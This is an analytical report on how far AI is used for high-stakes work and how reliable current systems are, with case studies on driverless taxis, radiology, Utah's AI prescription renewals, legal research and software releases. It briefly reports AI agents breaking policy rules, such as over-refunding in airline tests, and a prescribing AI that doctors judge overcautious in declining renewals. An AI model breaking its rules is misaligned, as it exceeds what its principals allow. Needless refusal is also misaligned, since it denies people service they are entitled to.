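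The ranking of occupations barely changed under looser and stricter caps. But even the loosest version lowers the index as risk rises, so the exercise can't show how the ranking would look if firms ignored risk. The model is a reasonable way to work out what would follow if firms automated less where risk is higher, but checking whether they do would require data on what firms have automated.

Gao and Huang asked 31 experts to rate the risk of 100 of the activities. On the 34 where the four models disagreed most, the experts from legal, management and similar roles gave an average risk rating of 2.86, compared with the models' 2.51. On the activities where the models agreed, the experts' scores were slightly lower than the models'. If other models also underrate risk in ambiguous cases, Claude's risk ratings of a million agent actions could be a little too low. But Gao and Huang's models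 were small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards, so the bias may not carry over to Claude.

### Is it trivial work?

People use AI for serious work as well as menial tasks. Anthropic's January report (2026) found that the tasks people bring to Claude take 14.4 years of schooling on average, compared with 13.2 across the economy. In a later report, Anthropic matched work conversations to occupations and found that those from the best-paid third used about twice as much computing as those from the worst-paid third. Users in the best-paid group also went back and forth with Claude about 1.5 times as often. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people stay involved in the most valuable work, and some of the extra conversation may be checking.

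Firms don't seem to reserve AI for tasks that are cheap to run, either. Appel and colleagues found that business customers used Claude more for categories of work that cost more. Computer and mathematical tasks, for example, cost over 50% more than sales tasks but dominate usage. When they compared otherwise similar tasks, a 1% higher cost went with only 0.29% less use. The cost here is what Anthropic charges for running the model, so it doesn't measure the harm an error would do. The findings do suggest that firms care more about what the work is worth to them than about the price of running the model.

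None of these figures measures stakes, and demanding work isn't always the most important work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports on a study of about 207,000 Claude sessions by researchers. Data analysis made up 33.7% of those sessions, and 48.1% of researchers' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic estimated that data analysis takes up 27.6% of researchers' time, but scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

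The clearest exceptions to "low stakes first" are outside firms. On weekends, the share of Claude conversations that are personal rises from around 35% to just under 50%, and Anthropic found that people shift from business letters and slide decks towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. A wrong answer to a medical question could do far more damage than a clumsy slide, and nobody reviews the answer before the user sees it. Users can ask a doctor before acting on it, and many probably do. But someone deciding whether to ask Claude about chest pain at 3 a.m. is comparing it with having nobody to ask, rather than with a careful employee who errs 2% of the time.

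### What else could explain the pattern?

At least four things other than stakes could push AI towards software and paperwork and away from surgery.

Anthropic notes that people can run code to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take the same expertise as doing it. Ease of checking is only partly a rival to low stakes as an explanation of where AI is used, because being easy to check is part of what makes a task low-stakes. The distinction still matters for forecasts. If people avoid using AI for medical work because they can't check it, a better way of checking would open that work up to AI even if the models didn't improve. If they avoid it because a single missed error could kill someone, they will also want much more reliable models.

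AI use depends partly on whether a task can be done digitally. In Bick and colleagues' survey, nobody reported using AI to drive trucks or collect biological specimens from patients, but nobody used it to tell customers what was on the menu either, which is a low-stakes task. All three require someone to be physically present. Among digital tasks, it also matters whether the information is all in one place. Appel and colleagues note that an agent can read a whole codebase from a central repository, while a good sales strategy may depend on things that only the account manager knows. They found that a 1% longer input was associated with only a 0.38% longer output, so complex work needs disproportionately more background material.

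Usage records from AI companies reflect the jobs of the people who signed up. About 30% of the Claude users who answered Anthropic's 2026 survey work in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers. Programming would therefore be common in Claude's usage records even if programming mistakes were dangerous.

Whether someone uses AI may depend more on the person than on the task. Bick and colleagues found that the task accounted for about 11% of the variation in whether workers used AI for it. Adding the individual worker raised this to 44%, while age, sex, race and education added almost nothing. The researchers think part of the reason is learning, since someone who has worked out how to use AI for one task will find the next one easier. Workers who had been using AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of the 4.7 tasks that workers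 do on average. If learning does play a part, AI could spread from a worker's safe tasks to riskier ones simply because the worker is used to it.

Bick and colleagues suggest that regulation, privacy and liability may explain why so few people use AI to prescribe treatments or order medical tests. Lawmakers usually regulate work because mistakes in it are serious, so the effects of regulation and high stakes are hard to separate in the data. But a firm that weighs expected losses will reconsider using AI as soon as error rates fall, while a rule that only a doctor may prescribe a drug remains in force until somebody changes it.

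Prescribing is almost useless for choosing between these explanations, because all of them predict that people will rarely use AI for it. Legal research is more informative. It is digital, the law generally allows people to use AI for it, errors are hard to find and some are very expensive, yet half of the people who do it use AI. Office equipment is also informative, because AI use there is low even though the stakes are low. Across groups of similar tasks, Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores account for about 44% of the variation in use, and those scores barely reflect how serious an error would be. Stakes may still matter, particularly in medicine, but whether AI can do the work and who does it look like larger influences so far.

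### Has the pattern changed during 2026?

The mix of tasks people use AI for has changed less than the number of people using it. Bick and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.76 between tasks' adoption rates in November 2025 and May 2026, and some of the difference between the two months must be sampling noise. More people used AI for work over that period, but the average user spent about the same number of hours a week on it.

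Use of Claude has become slightly less concentrated in the most common tasks. Anthropic's March report shows that the top ten tasks made up 19% of conversations on the chat website in February, down from 24% in November. Claude's newest users bring tasks from lower-paid work than early adopters did, but those tasks aren't necessarily lower-stakes.

People are also handing over more of each task. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. How much people delegate depends heavily on the product. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article on Anthropic's chat products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained one request from a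 person. About two-thirds of the difference in autonomy between the products came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task in Claude Code.

Handing whole tasks to agents could raise the stakes even if people keep using AI for the same things. A blog post that its author has revised 13 times is unlikely to still contain a made-up quotation, but a post that an agent wrote from a single request could easily contain one unless somebody reads it before it goes online.

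Reports from inside companies suggest that AI is moving beyond code. Wilmers and colleagues found that as agents spread through Anthropic, the company closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts, and that staff now build tools to monitor their agents. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), a set of 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Neither Anthropic nor its customers are typical companies. But a mistake in a contract can be much more expensive than a failed software test, so if other companies follow, the risk scores from February will soon be too low.

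## How reliable are AI systems now?

If firms start using AI for contracts and other expensive work, the damage will depend on how often it fails and what happens when it does. The usual measure of AI performance, an average success rate, leaves out much of this. Suppose three AI systems each process 90% of a shop's refunds correctly. System A fails only on refunds in foreign currencies, so the shop can give those to a clerk and leave the rest to the AI. System B fails on a random tenth, so a clerk has to check every refund. System C also fails at random, but each failure deletes the customer's account.

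Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions the system will work in, and evidence from those conditions. The evidence may no longer hold if someone changes the model, the prompt or the tools, so the standard is hard to meet when developers replace their models every few months.

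### How much has reliability improved?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields. The researchers took 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and tested them as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks whose answer keys had passed an earlier audit. Each agent tried every task five times.

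Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. In one of the researchers' examples, an airline's agent approves a refund on three tries out of five and denies it on the other two, for the same request under the same policy. If p is the share of tries that succeed, the score for the task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or even if it always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.04 for the refund agent. The overall consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing each time.

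Robustness is whether the agent still works when conditions change. The researchers made tools time out, changed the format of dates and reworded the instructions. Most models handled the broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse with reworded instructions.

Predictability is whether the agent can predict when it is likely to fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. When a well-calibrated agent is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the separate skill of being more confident about the tasks it got right than about the ones it got wrong.

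Safety here means how often the agent breaks a rule, for example by refunding more than the customer paid, and how much harm that does. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters.

The scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that accompanies the study, show how little most of these qualities differ between the weakest and strongest agents:

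| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Predictability accounts for about four-fifths of the rise in overall reliability, and greater accuracy could explain most of that contribution. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always reported 90% confidence would score 0.32 if it succeeded on 16.7% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeded on 80%, though it would be no better at spotting its own mistakes.

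Discrimination, an agent's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, has barely improved overall. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 and the least accurate scored 0.57, where random guessing gets 0.5. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found the same problem on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results. Accuracy there had nearly reached its ceiling, yet no agent seemed to beat random guessing at discrimination. This matters a great deal for high-stakes work, because a firm can limit its review to doubtful cases only if the AI's confidence helps predict whether it is right. Otherwise, the firm has to check everything or accept that some errors will get through.

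Safety has improved more clearly. The least accurate agent broke no rules in 67% of tasks, compared with 99% for the most accurate. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. But a language model judged the violations, and there were too few airline tasks to reveal rare disasters.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons they could be wrong that reliability will hold AI back. One is that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. A straight line through their scores would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect progress to follow that line, because they think cutting failures from 10% to 1% will be about as hard as cutting them from 1% to 0.1%. Their choice of scale also affects how slow the progress looks. Between the two agents in the table, failures fell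 by a factor of four, while the gap to a perfect reliability score halved.

They think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% to make the rest irrelevant for autonomous work with high stakes, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for that. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, sets a similar limit of about one run in 100,000 damaging an existing service. It reports that no current system is close, and that going from 95% to 97% success changes little. The newest models in the Princeton tests were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so today's best models probably score higher. However, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors without being more reliable on GAIA.

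### How often is AI's work good enough to use?

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) cover far more kinds of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They collected more than 60,000 ratings of answers from 41 language models to more than 6,000 of O*NET's tasks. All the tasks were at least partly text-based, and GPT-4 had estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time they take. Workers with relevant experience rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to what a manager would think of it, and 7 or above meant the manager could use it without edits.

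| Standard, with no edits | Success across all models | Projected for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60% | 88–97% |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 78–91% |

The middle column includes small and old models. The best models reached a success rate of about 60% on 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Legal work had the lowest success rate of any job family, at 49.8%, and the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69%. The low score for law may reflect stricter raters as well as worse answers.

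Failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and the 2030 column assumes this continues. Mertens and colleagues call this a fast scenario because growth in computing power could slow. But their data end in 2025, before a year of rapid progress, so the projection could also underestimate progress.

If the projection is right and AI fails on 3% to 12% of tasks in 2030, it would be good enough for a great deal of office work. For high-stakes work, the earlier example of a person who costs $50 and errs 2% of the time gives a rough idea. If every AI failure were an uncaught error, unchecked AI would be the better choice only where an error costs less than $490 at a 12% failure rate, or less than $4,900 at 3%. If failures kept halving at the same pace, AI would reach a 99.9% success rate 11 to 19 years after 2030.

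A rating below 7 doesn't necessarily mean that an error would go uncaught. Some of the failures would be letters so clumsy that anyone would rewrite them, which takes a few minutes. Others would be plausible but wrong. The ratings don't distinguish between the two, and some of the answers that passed may contain mistakes or omissions that the raters missed.

The models' success rate fell only slightly as tasks got longer, by about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length. On the fitted curve, they succeed on only 73% of one-minute tasks and about 57% of ten-hour tasks. For this kind of work, a firm can't make AI much more reliable by giving it shorter tasks.

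### How long a task can AI do reliably?

The best-known measure of AI progress, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, depends much more on task length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR gives each agent a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve that relates success to task length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

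Few employers would keep someone who failed half the time, so the horizons at stricter standards matter more here. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are always shorter than the 50% ones. How much shorter depends on how steep the curve is. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. A model with even odds on a 27-hour task would succeed:

- 80% of the time on tasks of about 6 hours 45 minutes,
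- 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes,
- 99.9% of the time on tasks of less than two minutes.

METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects 99% horizons to follow a trend similar to that of the 50% and 80% horizons. If they do, AI could become reliable soon. Assuming the same curve and a doubling every 3.6 months, a model would succeed on 99% of 27-hour tasks about two years from now, and on 99.9% about a year later.

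This forecast is very different from the 11 to 19 years after 2030 suggested by the worker ratings, mostly because the curves differ in steepness. When the curve is steep, a model that can do much longer tasks becomes very reliable on the ones it could already do, which doesn't happen when the curve is flat. Converting the fitted curve from Mertens and colleagues into time horizons gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds. The 80% figure is far outside the data and useless as a forecast, but it shows that you can't judge reliability from "27 hours" without the rest of the curve.

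METR's tasks may not represent real work well. They are self-contained, with clear goals and answers that a computer can check, and METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Its November update added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

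*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. In another comparison, Naam puts the benchmark-based frontier at 26.7 hours, 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI of about 12 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure is probably too high, because METR's 50% horizon only reached 27 hours in November and the 80% horizon must be shorter. If the 80% horizon were 6 hours 45 minutes, as in the example above, it would be about 34 times the OpenAI estimate.

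Even the smaller gap is very large, though weak AI may not account for all of it. Employees sometimes ask for things that are badly specified or impossible, and a person wouldn't succeed at those 80% of the time either. But a firm has to deal with the tasks its staff actually hand over, so the internal figures are a better guide to what it would get from AI.

The horizons are uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26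 AI systems and found that going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The trend in horizons is therefore better established than any one model's horizon.

METR also warns that a 50% horizon doesn't mean an AI has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. A GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that knew which tasks the AI always completed could automate them immediately, whatever the AI's average success rate. To identify those tasks, the firm would need to test the AI repeatedly on its own work, since the AI's confidence may not predict whether it will succeed.

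### Real projects

Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects, have risen faster than almost any other measure. In October 2025, the best agent successfully completed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best success rate has therefore risen more than sixteenfold in about a year, while the failure rate has fallen by about 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%. The rise in successes should matter most to clients who can spot a bad result and throw it away, while the fall in failures should matter more to clients who can't easily tell good results from bad.

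Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ widely at real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and to prefer their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for firms that hope to have AI check AI's work.

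### What the tests leave out

Hardly any of these tests weight errors by the damage they cause. In METR's tasks and the worker ratings, a trivial failure counts the same as a disastrous one. Rabanser and colleagues do weight violations by severity, but they count a high-severity violation, such as destroying data, only four times as much as a low-severity one. It might cost a firm thousands of times as much. Firms would need to replace those weights with their own losses before using the scores to decide what to automate.

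The tests are also too small to show very high reliability. Even if an agent succeeded on all 130 runs (26 airline tasks, five times each) and the runs were independent, researchers could be 95% confident only that its failure rate was below about 2.3%. They would need about 300,000 runs without damage to show that it damages something less than once in 100,000 runs, and they would have to repeat those runs after a major update.

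The most important omission from these studies is the human error rate. Without it, a firm can't tell whether AI would make a dangerous task riskier or safer. The Remote Labor Index compares AI's work with a professional's, but it doesn't measure how often professionals deliver something unusable. Mertens and colleagues had workers rate only the AI's answers, so the share of human answers that would have scored 7 or above is unknown. METR has people attempt most of its tasks but bases each task's length only on the successful attempts. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed human attempts, the models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

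## What happens when AI becomes reliable enough for high-stakes work?

Driving is one of the few dangerous jobs in which researchers have measured how often both people and AI make mistakes. It is also the job in which a company has gone furthest in removing the person. Until then, AI saved almost no labour because someone still had to sit in the car and watch it.

In a post about when AI will transform the economy, Infante, a software engineer, uses a simpler example to show why. A translator can do a book of 5,000 sentences almost perfectly in 300 hours at $60 an hour, for $18,000. Checking a machine translation takes 100 hours even if it turns out to be flawless, and the translator has to redo anything that is wrong. The publisher could also print the machine's version unchecked and lose $50 of future business for every bad sentence. The machine itself costs next to nothing. If redoing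 a sentence takes as long as translating it from scratch, the costs per book are:

| Sentences the machine gets right | Machine plus human check | Machine alone | Human hours in the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $15,000 | $125,000 | 250 |
| 90% | $7,800 | $25,000 | 130 |
| 97% | $6,540 | $7,500 | 109 |
| 98% | $6,360 | $5,000 | 0 |
| 99.9% | $6,018 | $250 | 0 |

As the AI's reliability rises from 97% to 98%, the translators go from 109 hours of work per book to none. The publisher's costs fall by only about $1,500, because it now pays for mistakes instead of wages. Most of its savings come later, as the remaining mistakes disappear.

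If a bad sentence cost $500 instead of $50, the publisher would keep checking until the machine was about 99.8% accurate. Infante assumes that translators catch every mistake. Real reviewers miss some, so the publisher would stop checking somewhat earlier. Translators could gain work during the checking stage if cheaper translation led publishers to order translations of many more books.

### Driverless taxis

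Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began as a Google project in 2009. Infante notes that its cars could complete demonstration drives by 2010, but Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix. If a car needs help once in 10,000 miles and nobody can predict when, it still needs an alert person in it, who costs as much as a taxi driver.

A driving error can kill someone and end a company's self-driving business. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service the following year.

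No US regulator set a crash rate that Waymo had to beat before removing the driver. Waymo needs state permits in places such as California, but it judges for itself when its cars are ready, using what it calls a safety case. Regulators don't collect the data needed for such a threshold. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

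Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on similar streets, over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| An airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 |

In the first row, Waymo had about three crashes where average drivers would have had about 58. Waymo chose the method, and it raised the human figure for all injuries to allow for unreported crashes. But it did not do this for serious injuries, where its advantage is largest, and the benchmark leaves out freeways.

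IIHS, a research institute that US car insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and found 68% fewer of them per mile than among human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in all counted crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

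Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over the same distance. That average also includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so a sober professional would be a fairer comparison for a taxi company, and probably a harder one to beat.

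Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) illustrates the labour saving. In February, about 70 people were on duty at any time to help a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles a week and gave over 400,000 rides. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, human drivers would have needed 200,000 hours a week, about 17 times the hours the remote staff worked. This comparison leaves out cleaners, mechanics and engineers. The remote staff answer questions from the car, which can reject their advice, and Waymo says they don't drive it. Senator Markey's office has asked federal regulators to investigate how much companies rely on these workers, and is drafting a bill to restrict their use.

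Use of Waymo's cars grew very quickly after the company removed the drivers. Its total driverless miles have doubled about every five months since passing one million in early 2023. Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) that Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September. The company plans to expand its fleet from roughly 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited by Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026).

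Growth in California has been less steady. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million rides there in September, up 50% on a year earlier. But rides fell 3% over the quarter as a whole, probably in part because Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Its cars drove nearly half of their miles in the state without a passenger, which would be hard to afford with a paid driver in every car.

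Human drivers seem to be losing some income. The Rideshare Guy, a trade newsletter, reports that hourly pay fell by 3.8% to 6.9% over a year in four cities with driverless taxis and rose by 1.0% in places without them. The data come from Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings. Quartz reports that drivers in five cities with driverless taxis completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour at the end of 2025 than a year before. Gridwise warns in *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* that it can't separate the effect of driverless taxis from other changes in those cities.

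### Reading medical scans

In radiology, a patient may die if a radiologist misses a tumour, and a false alarm can send a healthy person for a biopsy. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. By the end of the 2010s, several AI systems had matched specialists on test sets of images.

The best evidence from real patients is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, AI scored each mammogram for risk, and only the riskiest got a second reader. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group. The AI group also had fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but the trial showed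 only that AI-assisted screening was no worse on that measure.

Radiologists in the AI arm did 44% fewer readings, but the whole reduction came from dropping the second reader. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the same approach would not reduce the number of readings.

US rules keep that one reader in place. Federal mammography standards require a qualified physician to interpret every exam, however well software performs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each AI product for a stated use, and in radiology that use has almost always been to help a radiologist. By mid-2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology.

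Regulators have allowed a few exceptions. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system called IDx-DR to detect eye damage from diabetes without a specialist looking at the image. Its developer had agreed in advance to beat 85% on sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes it finds, and 82.5% on specificity, the share of healthy ones it clears. In a trial of 900 patients it scored 87% and 91%. Four years later ChestLink got a European safety mark. It reports chest X-rays on its own when it is very confident that they are normal and leaves the rest to radiologists, so its safety depends on how well it can predict its own errors. Agents based on language models have improved little at this.

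Demand for radiologists has grown. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Faster reading can lead hospitals to order more scans, and radiologists spend much of their time on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues. So even an AI allowed to read scans alone might not affect radiologists the way the last percentage point affects Infante's translators.

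### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing what happens when a state relaxes its rules first. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own rules for a company called Doctronic, and the FDA has signalled it won't step in. Since January, people in Utah have been able to pay $4 to renew a prescription for any of about 190 drugs through Doctronic's AI, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

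The harm from a bad renewal tends to build up slowly. According to KSL, Utah's medical licensing board worries that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Patients on some of the drugs, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, also need blood tests, and researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found no public evidence that the AI can see the results.

Utah chose prescription renewals partly because the task is narrow, and it excludes controlled drugs. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, officials explain that they become less willing to test AI as the harm from a wrong answer grows and becomes harder to undo. The severity of the harm and the difficulty of undoing it are two of the three things that determine a task's stakes.

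The required standard is agreement with doctors. In a similar pilot by Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, a doctor checks each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The AI must agree with the doctor more than 98% of the time. Doctors review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and agreement must be above 99%. After that, the state requires only monthly random samples.

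These tests would catch a careless system, but they could easily miss a rare and dangerous fault. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance of no such case in the first 250 requests and a 29% chance of none in all 1,250. Measuring agreement with a doctor also gives every disagreement the same weight, whether it concerns a missing detail or a lethal combination of drugs.

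Doctronic's results so far are decent but don't show that it is ready to work alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. Counting approval by either of two doctors raises the agreement rate to 97%. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

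By the end of September, the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns after two doctors had disagreed with the AI. If the AI had completed all 13, they would make up more than 2% of its completed renewals. Doctronic reports no adverse events.

There is no good human error rate to compare this with. A state memo from May weighs the value of seeing a patient's full medical record against the information clinicians normally have when they renew a drug. That is the right comparison, because a busy doctor approving a colleague's refill may not study the record either. But to learn how often doctors get renewals wrong, someone would have to put ordinary renewals through the same double review.

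The pilot has probably saved very little work, because in the first phase a doctor reviews every refill for safety. When the medical board demanded an immediate suspension in April, the Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) because a licensed physician was still checking every decision.

In a newer pilot, Utah allowed an AI in October to write first prescriptions for acne, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). The state's rules require two doctors to approve each prescription at the start, which may be more human work than an ordinary appointment needs. If the AI does well enough for long enough, doctors will check as few as one in ten, so the work could fall from two reviews per prescription to a tenth of one.

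Liability remains unclear. Officials say that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription, that companies must insure themselves or buy malpractice cover that includes AI, and that they may not broadly disclaim responsibility for harm. A JAMA Internal Medicine paper reports that Doctronic's terms of service deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration. A cap may not count as a broad disclaimer, but its effect on an injured patient would probably be much the same. The insurance requirement could also become harder to meet, since insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies.

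### Legal work

Some lawyers began using AI for high-stakes work before it was reliable. An invented precedent can lose a case, embarrass the lawyer and waste a judge's time. In 2023 a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Penalties have grown since. In 2025 a court official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 over a brief with false citations, and a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case. The researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 such incidents in his public database by the end of 2025.

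Under a long-standing rule, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. The American Bar Association confirmed in 2024 that lawyers remain responsible for work they do with AI, and no court has set an accuracy level at which they may stop checking that work.

Researchers at Stanford tested AI tools built for legal research and found that they gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Newer tools are probably better. Nobody has a comparable figure for lawyers working alone, who also misread cases and cite ones that later courts have overruled.

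Use kept growing anyway, and half of the Americans who do legal research as part of their jobs now regularly use AI for it. That isn't necessarily reckless, since the lawyers who ended up in Charlotin's database had skipped a very easy check. Missed precedents are more worrying, because the other side may never point them out and no database will record the omissions.

Legal employment held up at first. The National Association for Law Placement found that 93.4% of 2024 US law graduates had jobs ten months after graduating, a record. As long as lawyers have to read everything before signing it, AI saves them time on research but not on reading. But what counts as a "reasonable inquiry" can change. Lawyers already trust databases to tell them whether a case is still good law, and few check by hand. If judges come to see a very accurate AI the same way, lawyers could stop checking its work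 without any change in the rules.

### Releasing software

Releasing a change to a live system can be the riskiest step in programming, because a fault that is harmless on a programmer's laptop can then affect many users. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and closing doctors' surgeries.

Each company mostly sets its own standard for software releases. Typically, a change must pass automated tests and get a second person's approval, and it goes to a small share of users first. Starting with a small share lowers the stakes, because a mistake does less damage and engineers can reverse it more easily.

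The evidence on errors is mostly indirect. DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys software teams, estimated in 2024 that a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 7.2% fall in release stability. A year later, about 90% of its respondents used AI at work. Teams that used it more now released software faster, but their releases were still less stable. These correlations rely on people's reports about their own teams, and they don't separate AI's mistakes from the effects of releasing more code.

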